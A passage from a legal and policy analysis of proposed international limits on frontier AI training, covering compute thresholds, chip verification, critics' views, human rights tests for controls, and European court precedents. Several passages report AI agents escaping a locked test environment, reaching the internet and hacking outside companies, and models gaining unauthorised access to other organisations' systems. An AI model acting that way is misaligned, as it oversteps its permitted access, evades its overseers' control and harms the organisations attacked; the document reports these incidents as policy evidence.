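A state could leave sooner, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the parties could respond before the newcomer was ready. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice and make a departing state give up its large chip clusters or disable them under supervision.

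Under Finke's rule, the government of the company in the example could give notice in January, and the company could train from May to July. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the company would have no cluster left to train on.

### Better algorithms

Any fixed compute limit weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would match the banned run in the example after a little over four years, several months before Finke's five-year agreement expired.

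The limit on hidden clusters would weaken in the same way. To keep giving the same protection, the 16-chip allowance would have to shrink by two-thirds every year, and after three years it would be less than one H100. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong even if it were.

This is their main reason for restricting research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. They also let the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change lasts 30 days, after which the United States and China must both approve it. Scholefield and colleagues would leave revisions to the safety institutes, which could use other measures alongside compute. Finke accepts that a compute limit alone would only slow progress.

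The threefold estimate comes from a period when companies could test new ideas on ever larger training runs, so a ban might itself slow the trend. But progress can also come in sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut compute needs about sevenfold on its own, equal to roughly two years of progress at the average rate. A treaty without research limits would offer little protection against another jump of that size.

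### Compute spent on running models

Limits on training do not cover what a company does with a model afterwards. Since OpenAI introduced its o-series of models in 2024, developers have increasingly improved results by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. This does not change the model's parameters, so it does not count as training under the draft agreement. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether thresholds should include this extra computation.

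In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence, so they would let people keep using them. That judgement is now harder to defend. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

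The company in the example does this kind of work for months. The draft's research rules would forbid it to use the model to invent better training methods, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. But an inspector would have to distinguish that work from ordinary programming on the same chips, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how difficult such monitoring would be. They see this as a reason to act early, but it also suggests that an agreement signed now would need stricter rules than the ones they drafted.

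### Whether inspectors could check

Scher and colleagues think a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The cluster in the example is therefore easy to find. The draft's limit of 16 chips is far below the smallest number anyone has shown to be detectable.

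Inspectors must find the chips and also establish what they are being used for. One method is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training needed much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow cables would effectively prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could also measure power consumption, install cameras, or repeat a declared computation to see whether they get the same result.

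Devices built into the chips could eventually do some of this remotely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that reliable versions would take two to five years to develop, but a year later they knew of no significant progress. Scholefield and colleagues rank such devices as the least feasible method of verification, behind inspections, remote sensing, and customs and financial records. Where no method gives enough assurance, the draft's solution is to switch the chips off and have inspectors confirm that they stay off.

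Nuclear inspections offer some encouragement that a treaty could be used to monitor AI chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 facilities, with over 1,400 cameras. But nuclear inspectors have had decades of practice, and nobody has yet tried to monitor AI chips on this scale.

The draft has a more avoidable weakness in its rules for surprise inspections. A state must open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus. The Council initially consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own secret data centre. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to rely on their intelligence services as well, and to offer asylum to whistleblowers. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so a large secret project would have to recruit from a fairly small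 group. These measures might well expose a violation, but they would not give inspectors access to the site.

### Bringing in the United States and China

The proposals in all three papers depend on the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped frontier development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the rules elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

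They said in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree. They reply that leaders who understood the danger would accept restrictions, since even a 10% chance of extinction is far more than governments tolerate in other fields. But many people accept that figure and still expect rivals to cheat. The proposal also lets governments start with less demanding measures. The two countries could first issue a joint declaration and set up secure lines of communication, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later accept limits.

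Scholefield and colleagues look to incentives. They review a proposal by Trager and others under which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with states that failed to meet international standards. This could persuade smaller countries to join, but only if the United States and China had already adopted the standards. Scholefield and colleagues also think people may respond only to evidence of actual harm, so they want companies to report accidents in the meantime.

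Such evidence has begun to appear. On 21 July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies.

### What governments and companies proposed in 2026

Four initiatives from the second half of 2026 show how far official and corporate opinion has moved, though none is based on human rights law. Only the November proposals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would directly constrain training, and they would need an act of Congress.

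Britain's plan is the most international. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, a 30 November statement from the Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of it. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, which gives the plan an advantage over the Council of Europe's Convention. Oversight and disclosure resemble principles in that Convention, but Burnham argues for them to keep humans in control, rather than to protect rights. The four subjects do not include a limit on training, so the Compact would be closer to the joint declaration Scher and colleagues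 propose as a first step than to their treaty.

The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six companies signed commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six include Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, as well as developers. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026), the White House said in December that the companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

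An auditor might notice a dangerous training run, but the accord leaves the decision to stop it with the company. That could change, since the administration is considering whether to give the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Many of the people who build the models want the government to prepare for something stronger. On 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day. OpenAI supported the statement as a company and said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", in a response reproduced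 by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories were not asking for a slowdown now, so the run in the example could go ahead. But the tools they want are largely the ones a compute treaty would need, which is probably the statement's main value to supporters of such a treaty.

Amodei asked for a slowdown in September. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the call, while policymakers were divided. In November, Amodei (2026), who opposes a general pause, proposed American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

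The waiting period deals with internal use more directly than any of the treaty drafts. After training ended, the company in the example could not use its new model to develop the successor until evaluators had had two or three months to examine it. The work could then go ahead unless they found a reason to stop it. The proposal would bind companies in the United States, where much of the world's AI compute is, but not their Chinese competitors.

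*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Safety advocates had already criticised a confidential bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. It would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*). The government would also have had to convince a court that the catastrophe was imminent (The Next Web, October 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*), which would be very hard to do for a model still in training.

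## The view that development should not be the object of control

A compute treaty would let governments stop a company from training a model that has not yet hurt anyone. Critics of this idea agree on little else. Many human rights organisations want strict law on the AI systems that harm people today. Free-market lawyers want as little law as possible, and some researchers would rather strengthen society's institutions than limit what AI can do. Critics can also object under human rights law, because monitoring computers and restricting research can infringe people's rights.

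### Harm that has already happened

On the eve of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Amnesty International's *Artificial Intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) warned against prioritizing "speculative discourses" about existential threats over people whom AI was already harming. Amnesty International UK's *Sunak's AI summit should consider possible discriminatory impact* gave the example of AI tools for catching benefit fraud, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had just promoted despite research on how such systems discriminate and how often officials misuse them. CDT's *Civil Society Communique* (2023), a joint statement that civil society groups at the summit signed, adds other examples, including biometric systems in migration and schools and software that influences workers' pay.

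In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*, Kak recalled Vice President Kamala Harris's point that the risk is already existential for an elderly person who is denied health cover, or for someone wrongly imprisoned because of facial recognition. A court can identify these victims, so human rights law can help them now.

The charge that frontier AI diverts attention is harder to prove. Ministers have limited time, and companies may prefer discussing a hypothetical catastrophe to discussing a lawsuit. An opinion article on PoliticsHome pointed out that Britain and the United States were trying to weaken the Council of Europe's Convention at the time of the summit. More recently, Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) criticised the British government for missing a 14 November deadline to answer a parliamentary report on AI and human rights. About two weeks later,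 Andy Burnham announced the plan for a Manchester Compact on human control. But the government might have neglected the report even if it had not been paying attention to frontier AI.

Some critics also object to the vocabulary. Gina Helfrich, in *The harms of terminology* (2024), wants researchers to reject the term "frontier AI" because a frontier suggests empty land, whereas companies build these models from other people's writing and use them on people who had no say. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) objects even to talking about "AI" as one thing, because a chatbot for children needs different rules from a program that sets grocery prices. That advice is sensible for most systems, but a frontier model can be both the chatbot and the pricing program. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* defends "frontier AI" as a useful term, while warning that governance should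 not cover only frontier models. A law can also avoid the term by specifying a number of computing operations.

The danger has become less speculative since 2023. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that, during testing, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four cases disclosed by Anthropic, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May. The organisations affected are identifiable victims, but a law that covered only customers' use of AI would not have covered these incidents, because no customer was involved.

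Part of the human rights movement has also come to support limits on AI. In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines and warned of existential risk, according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). A month later, Media Rights Agenda announced in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) that free-expression groups wanted a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI. The call had more than 60 supporters, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Fight for the Future calls for both accountability for the harm companies have already done and prevention of future harm.

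Even the letter to Burnham asks for duties across the whole AI lifecycle, which would include development. The objection is still sound as a point about priorities. A program that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits may have needed less than a billionth of the compute of a frontier model. No compute threshold will cover such a program, so a government that regulated only large training runs would leave most of today's victims without protection.

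### Sure benefits and uncertain dangers

In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a paper from the American technology think tank ITIF, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argue that governments already worry too much about AI. They attack the strict version of the precautionary principle, which makes a developer prove that its technology is harmless. They prefer an "innovation principle", which holds that most innovations benefit society and pose modest, reversible risks, so governments should let them go ahead. Under this principle, governments would rely mainly on competition, existing law and claims for damages, and add targeted rules where those fail.

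As a warning, proponents of this view cite research suggesting that genetically modified crops could have saved thousands of people who died of malnourishment in African countries that delayed approving them. Delay also harms people, although nobody can identify them individually. If the model in the running example would have helped chemists find a cancer drug a year sooner, a one-year ban on training it would lead to the deaths of patients whom the drug could have saved.

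Castro and McLaughlin would disagree with the rights organisations over almost any actual bill. They list a ban on government facial recognition as an unwise policy. In The Citizens' *AI Summit Press Release* (2023), however, Sam Grant of Liberty, a British civil liberties group, singled out that technology as already causing damage.

They also concede that precaution makes sense for nuclear power, because a mistake can be catastrophic. Their disagreement with supporters of a compute treaty is therefore about whether frontier AI resembles nuclear power. In 2019 they were sure it did not, and quoted an entrepreneur who compared building a murderous AI with accidentally building the space station out of Lego. That confidence is much harder to share now that developers themselves warn of losing control.

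John McGinnis, an American law professor, argues in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that if the United States gave up advanced AI, the worst governments would gain the advantage. He also thinks nobody could verify a worldwide ban, because AI research "can be done in a garage". He proposes government grants for "friendly AI" instead, awarded by panels of scientists as in medical research. He says one benefit would be earlier warning of dangers from other technologies.

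Developers can no longer train frontier AI in a garage, though they can still do some work on algorithms there. McGinnis was also too optimistic that programming an AI to weigh human values would cure its indifference to people. Developers in 2026 still cannot do this reliably.

The argument about rivals has lasted better, and Amodei gave it in November as one reason for opposing a pause. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that the United States should pause first to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. It should resume only if China insists on racing, and then as slowly as it safely can. Both positions rely on uncertain predictions about how China would behave.

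Most of the remaining dispute is about a danger whose probability nobody knows. If regulators knew it, the sum would be simple. Let p be the probability of a disaster, L the loss it would cause, r the share of the risk that a control removes, and C the cost of the control. The control is worth having if

p × r × L > C

Suppose a six-month delay costs society $50 billion and halves the risk of a disaster that would kill ten million people. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American agencies use, the disaster would cost $100 trillion. The delay pays for itself if the probability of disaster without it is above 0.1%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate Huw Price's argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

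The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is generally skeptical of precaution. In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein argues that every decision carries risks, including the decision to do nothing, so a government that took precautions against all of them could neither act nor refrain from acting. But *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear* (2005) makes an exception for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. In those cases, regulators may do best to follow "maximin" and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein calls this the Anti-Catastrophe Principle.

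Maximin can be ruinous if a government applies it to every imaginable disaster. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, a later paper by Sunstein, therefore also considers how much worse one worst case is than the other and how much would be lost by choosing the cautious option. Among the proposals for frontier AI, Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would sacrifice little and might prevent something terrible. A halt of several decades might also prevent it, but would sacrifice medicines and wealth on a vast scale, so its supporters need a more definite argument about how probable the disaster is. Maximin is also inconclusive for someone like McGinnis, who thinks a hostile state having the only advanced AI would be a catastrophe too.

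Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, replies that too much regulation is a tiny mistake compared with too little, and that society is unlikely to forget to restart such a useful technology. The second claim is doubtful, since many European countries still do not grow genetically modified crops. A time limit on restrictions would help, provided governments did not renew them out of habit.

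### Resilience instead of limits

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast that transformation happens. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. In their view, AI executives who predict a century of progress in a few years ignore such bottlenecks, and so do critics who see slowing AI development as the main way to keep people safe.

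Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If that is right, limits on who may train or own a model cannot be the main defence, and society must be able to withstand misuse. For cyberattacks, this could mean repairing software faster and ensuring hospitals can work offline. They call such resilience the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks, though they accept that slowing change can gain useful time.

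Others are taking up the idea. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience", according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). But *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks.

Resilience has two advantages over a treaty. It works against models from countries that never signed one, and it fits the contingency planning that states should already be doing under General Comment 36. It is weakest where harm is too fast or too widespread for anyone to recover.

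It also offers little protection against the internal use in the running example. The bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues describe are mostly outside the laboratory, and a company that uses its model to build the next one needs no clinical trial, no customers and hardly any outside approval. They answer that AI cannot yet do open-ended research. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier AI agents produced. By contrast, they say, progress has been rapid on tasks whose results are easy to check. But much AI research is easy to check, because a better training method produces a better score. They plan to repeat the tests regularly, which is wise, since a single success by an agent would make their answer much less reassuring.

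### When a control infringes rights

A state may restrict privacy, expression or scientific freedom, but only if the restriction passes a test that courts and UN committees word in slightly different ways:

1. Legality. A published law must authorise the restriction, precisely enough for people to know what it forbids, and must limit officials' discretion.
2. Legitimate aim. The restriction must serve a purpose such as national security, public health or the rights of others.
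3. Necessity. It must actually help, and no milder measure may work as well.
4. Proportionality. The good it does must outweigh the damage to the right.

General Comment 31 requires a state to demonstrate that any restriction it places on Covenant rights is necessary. Preventing mass death is plainly a legitimate aim, so disputes about frontier AI will mostly concern the other three requirements.

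American practice in 2026 raised a problem of legality. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that a testing programme the government called voluntary had in effect become compulsory licensing. The administration had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI had apparently limited GPT 5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. If that account is right, a company could not have looked up the rule it had to obey. A licensing statute with a stated threshold would be formally stricter but easier to defend.

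Companies have no rights under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but their employees and users do. Article 17 protects privacy, and Article 19 protects expression, including the freedom to seek and share information. The European Convention on Human Rights does protect companies to some extent.

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights sets out a right to science. It gives everyone the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, and requires states to respect the freedom "indispensable for scientific research". The UN committee that monitors the treaty reads this as a right to take part in science as well as to receive its products. The committee's General Comment No. 25 (2020) also endorses precaution against serious and irreversible harm, while warning that precaution should not obstruct beneficial science. Article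 15 therefore gives patients, students and researchers a reason to complain if a government blocks useful work without good cause, but it does not give a company a right to train whatever it likes.

### Registering data centres

A law might require anyone with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips to tell a regulator where the chips are, who owns them and who rents them. Such a law would be precise and probably necessary, because a government cannot supervise training runs without knowing where they could happen. The resulting register would hold very little personal information.

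*Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013) suggests that European judges would let officials demand a list of chips. Norwegian tax officials had made a far more intrusive demand, for a copy of everything on a server that several companies shared, including employees' private emails. The European Court of Human Rights found that this interfered with the companies' rights but did not violate them, because the law contained adequate safeguards.

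*Ninety-five theses on AI* provides a different argument for the register. It describes compute thresholds as the least burdensome way to single out the leading laboratories, and points out that rules based on use often cover far more companies. A necessity test favours a measure that does not affect most people.

The case for controlling computing power weakens as the size threshold falls. A register of clusters of more than 16 chips, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would include university departments and small firms. Requiring them to register would probably still be justifiable, but it would be harder to justify making a hospital move the chips it uses to analyse scans to a supervised building.

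### Monitoring inside the chips

The device's risk to privacy depends largely on what it reports. A chip that reports only its country or the number of operations it has performed reveals little about anyone. But the processors that train models also run them for millions of users, so letting an official read the data passing through a chip could expose medical records and private conversations.

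In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court considered a Russian law that required the messaging service Telegram to help the authorities decrypt messages. The Court accepted that complying would weaken encryption for every user, including people under no suspicion, and held the requirement disproportionate. A government that required a backdoor in every AI chip would face the same objection. Criminals and foreign spies might exploit it too, and a remote off switch would be an attractive target.

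Necessity is also hard to show for now, because a device that does not yet work reliably cannot be necessary, and ordinary inspections are less intrusive. Once they worked, counters in large data centres would probably pass the test if they reported only totals and an independent body controlled the information. A device that reads content would probably fail, as would any compulsory monitor in a home computer.

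### Banning publication

A ban on publishing research is the most doubtful of the three measures, because it silences people before anyone has judged what they want to say. The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 34 (2011) requires a state to show a "direct and immediate connection" between the expression and the threat. Step-by-step instructions for making a pathogen more infectious meet that standard. A paper on training language models with less compute usually does not, since thousands of people could use it harmlessly and the danger depends on what a few others do with it.

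Secrecy also tends to fail. In 1979 an American court temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. In *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court held that Britain could no longer justify an order stopping newspapers from reporting on a spy's memoir once the book was on sale in the United States. A ban on publishing an AI paper would likewise lose its justification if the method was already public in another country.

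There is a serious argument that the research ban Scher and colleagues propose is necessary, since the milder measure, a limit on compute alone, weakens as algorithms improve. But the ban covers research that greatly improves general-purpose AI, a category so broad that a doctoral student could hardly know in advance whether a thesis was legal. It would also cover methods that make AI cheaper for poor countries, which Article 15 is meant to help, and work that safety researchers need to read. As drafted, the ban would probably fail the test of legality and perhaps that of proportionality.

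A narrower rule might pass if it named particular techniques, expired after a year or two unless lawmakers renewed it, and let researchers challenge a refusal before an independent court. It could also allow them to publish a finding without the details that make it dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI did something like this voluntarily with the weaknesses they found in cryptography.

### Human rights law as a limit

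Governments could not avoid these requirements by putting the controls in a treaty. In *Al-Dulimi v. Switzerland* (2016), Switzerland had frozen a man's assets to comply with United Nations sanctions. The European Court held that Swiss judges should at least have checked that putting him on the sanctions list was not arbitrary. A researcher banned from publishing by an international AI agency could make a similar complaint against the state that enforced the ban.

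The Covenant lets a state suspend its duties on privacy and expression when a public emergency threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. An attack on hospitals by a model that had escaped control might qualify as such an emergency, but a general fear of future models would not. A decades-long halt to development is also hard to describe as an emergency measure.

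Human rights law is therefore more specific about how governments may control frontier AI than about whether they must. It can require whoever sets a compute threshold to publish it, collect no more data than the purpose requires, and answer to a court, but it cannot determine what the threshold should be. These conditions would rule out few of the registration, testing and licensing schemes that governments and companies have proposed, but governments would have to drop or rewrite most of the powers over research and private computers.

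Human rights treaties protect researchers unevenly in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy and expression, but not the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which contains the right to science. China has ratified only the second. An American researcher could also rely on the First Amendment, which makes bans on publication very hard to obtain, whereas a Chinese researcher has no comparable protection in practice. A treaty that placed the same restrictions on research in both countries could therefore bind Chinese scientists immediately but be delayed for years by litigation in the United States.

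## Whether human rights courts can act on an uncertain, shared and future danger

No human rights court is known to have ruled on whether a state must protect people from catastrophic AI risk. The closest evidence comes from court rulings on climate change and pollution, where the danger was partly uncertain, many people had contributed to it, and much of the harm was still to come. Most of these rulings come from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against Council of Europe member states, normally after applicants have gone through the national courts.

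Suppose the company in the running example trains its model in a European state that has no law on frontier AI. Some residents, and an association they founded, complain that the state is failing in its duty under Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights to protect their lives and their private and family life. They must show that they are entitled to sue, that the danger is real enough, and that the state's inaction contributes to it. They also need a court with jurisdiction over the right state and an order that would make a difference. All of this becomes harder if the company is in the United States.

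### What the courts decided

In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), four older women and an association of more than 2,000, whose average age was 73, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change and that heatwaves endangered their health. The Court found, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had violated Article 8. Swiss law had required emissions to fall 20% from 1990 levels by 2020, but they fell only about 11%. Switzerland also had no binding targets for 2025 to 2030 and no carbon budget, which is a limit on total future emissions.

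On the same day, the judges rejected a complaint about heatwaves and wildfires that six young Portuguese people had brought against 33 states. In *Duarte Agostinho and Others against Portugal and 32 Others* (European Court of Human Rights, 2024), the Court held that it could consider only the complaint against Portugal, where the applicants lived, and that they should have gone to the Portuguese courts first.

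*Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (European Court of Human Rights, 2025) concerned decades of dumping, burying and burning waste in part of Campania, near Naples. About 2.9 million people live in the area, according to the Court's press release, *Prolonged inaction by Italian State on widespread dumping* (2025), and authorities had recorded higher cancer rates and polluted groundwater. The Court unanimously found that Italy had violated the right to life.

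In 2016 Norway awarded ten oil licences in the Arctic, and environmental groups complained that it had not properly assessed the effect on the climate. In *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (European Court of Human Rights, 2025), the Court unanimously found that Norway had not violated Article 8. It also rejected claims about discrimination, climate anxiety and Indigenous rights, as Heri and Jamali (2025) explain in *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg*.

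Two other courts gave advisory opinions on climate change in 2025. The International Court of Justice said that states must use due diligence to protect the climate, which includes regulating private companies (Norton Rose Fulbright, *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*). All fifteen judges agreed, and the law firm Freshfields expects the opinion to carry significant weight even though it does not bind states (*ICJ issues landmark advisory opinion on States' legal obligations*). The Inter-American Court of Human Rights answered questions from Chile and Colombia in *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025). Celorio (2025, *Advisory Opinion 32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights*) regards the Inter-American opinion's main innovation as "enhanced due diligence", a stricter standard of care for the climate emergency.

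### Who may sue

The European Court does not accept complaints on behalf of the general public. An applicant must be a victim, meaning someone personally affected by the state's failure. Since climate change affects everybody to some degree, the Court set a very high bar for individuals in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. They must be especially intensely exposed to the effects of climate change and have a pressing need for individual protection. The four women who applied as individuals showed that heatwaves made their lives harder, but the judges thought they could manage with the precautions available in Switzerland and declared their complaints inadmissible.

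The association could sue because it was lawfully established, existed to defend the rights of people threatened by climate change, and genuinely represented them. It did not have to prove that any member would qualify as a victim. The Court reasoned that climate change is a common concern of humankind and that the people who will suffer most have little or no say in today's decisions. Both points also apply to catastrophic AI risk.

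But nine months later, in *Cannavacciuolo*, the Court denied the associations standing. It accepted applications from individuals who lived in municipalities that Italy had officially listed as affected, and rejected those from people who lived elsewhere. Standing for associations therefore looks like an exception for climate change, and the residents would have to argue for another one. In the Swiss case, the Court relied partly on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives environmental groups wide access to the courts, and on a survey showing that most member states already let such groups sue. The residents would have less support for their argument because no similar treaty covers AI safety groups.

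The residents would probably fail if they complained as individuals. An engineered pandemic would threaten someone living next to the data centre no more than someone at the other end of the country, and no official list of affected towns could single them out. Their association has a better chance, but not a strong one. The ordinary rules do apply to harm that a model has already caused. Someone the police arrested because of a model's false tip could complain individually, though the case would be about that arrest and not about the company's next training run.

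National courts may accept such cases more readily. Portuguese law, for example, lets people sue to protect the environment without showing a direct interest. Judges who dismiss such a case too casually can violate the right of access to a court, as the Swiss courts did when they failed to engage seriously with the association's claim. But that right covers only rights that exist in national law, so the residents may have nothing to enforce if the state has no law on frontier AI.

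### How real the danger must be

Article 2 applies only if there is a "real and imminent" risk to life. In climate cases, the European Court takes this to mean a serious, genuine and "sufficiently ascertainable" threat that is reasonably close in place and time. The Court doubted whether the failings in Swiss climate policy met this test and decided the case under Article 8 alone.

The European Court of Human Rights went further in the Campania pollution case. According to the judgment's headnote, it found that the state had a duty to protect life, and that scientific uncertainty about the pollution's precise effects on an applicant's health did not remove that duty.

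This is probably the best precedent the residents have, but the uncertainty in it was fairly narrow. The waste was already in the ground and, as in *Tătar*, nobody questioned that the hazard existed. The doubt was about what the waste would do to particular people. The residents should therefore rely as far as possible on past events, such as the hacking by OpenAI's escaped agents in July 2026. Because nobody died, that incident is more useful under Article 8, which covers privacy, than under Article 2.

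Article 8 can also apply before anything goes wrong. In *Hardy and Maile v. the United Kingdom* (2012), people living near two liquefied gas terminals in Wales feared an explosion. The Court accepted that potential exposure to a dangerous activity was enough to bring the case under Article 8, but found that Britain had regulated the terminals adequately. A disaster caused by a frontier model may likewise be unlikely but would be terrible. However, engineers understand how a gas terminal might explode much better than how a model might cause a disaster, and the terminal's neighbours are easy to identify.

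The residents would also have trouble getting evidence. The Court normally requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but it is more flexible when only the government has the relevant information. In the example, the company has the information and the government has never asked for it. It would be perverse to let the government win because the residents lack this evidence, since *Tătar* suggests that failing to assess a danger can itself be a violation.

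### Whether the state's failure matters

Switzerland argued that its emissions were too small to make a difference. The European Court of Human Rights replied that applicants need not prove that the harm would not have occurred "but for" the state's failure. It is enough that reasonable measures would have had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". A state also cannot excuse itself by pointing to what other states are doing.

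The International Court of Justice similarly considers that a state must make reparation for its breach even if other states also caused the same harm, according to Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*. Foster (2025), a law professor at the University of Auckland, thinks the court's advisory opinion also outlines how claimants could prove causation.

The residents should have a strong case on causation if the company is in their own country. The European judges found causation difficult in the climate cases because emissions come from countless ordinary activities, such as farming and heating. In the example, one company is training one model, and an official with the right powers could test the model or stop the run. It should not matter that a terrorist might be the one to misuse the model. Organised criminals were often responsible for the dumping in Campania, but Italy was still liable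 for failing to deal with it.

The government's best reply is that a foreign rival would soon build the same model anyway. This argument is stronger for AI than for climate change, because every tonne of carbon dioxide that a country avoids reduces warming slightly. Whether stopping one AI company reduces the danger depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose that five companies each train a model, and that each model has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is

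1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

If the state stops one of the five companies, the exponent falls to 4 and the chance to about 3.9%. This reduction offers a real prospect of preventing harm. But if every model above a certain level of ability would cause the disaster, and a rival will reach that level six months later, stopping one company only postpones the disaster. Nobody can yet tell a court which description is closer to the truth. A postponement might still satisfy the Court's test if the state used the time to prepare.

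### If the developer is abroad

Now suppose the company is in Tennessee. The residents cannot bring a case against the United States at the European Court of Human Rights, because it is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. They can still complain about their own government, which is responsible for protecting people on its territory. But that government has no power to license or stop a training run in the United States.

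The residents' government could still limit the consequences, however. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the Court said that states must cut emissions and also adopt "adaptation measures" against the worst effects of climate change. For AI, these might include preparing hospitals for an engineered pandemic, or making companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers and orders. The residents might well win a claim that their government had neglected such precautions, but that claim would be about resilience and would not restrict what the American company could train.

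The residents would have no more recourse against a frontier developer in a neighbouring European country. The young people in *Duarte Agostinho* argued that a state has jurisdiction over them if it controls the activities that endanger their rights. The Court agreed that states have ultimate control over emissions from their territory and that climate change is a "truly existential" problem for humankind. But it held that a state must control the person, not just that person's interests. Otherwise, it reasoned, states would owe duties to people almost anywhere in the world, and the European Convention on Human Rights would become "a global climate-change treaty".

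The same reasoning would presumably stop judges from turning the European Convention on Human Rights into a global AI treaty. If France hosted a frontier laboratory and failed to regulate it, people in Strasbourg could complain against France, but people a few kilometres away in Germany could not.

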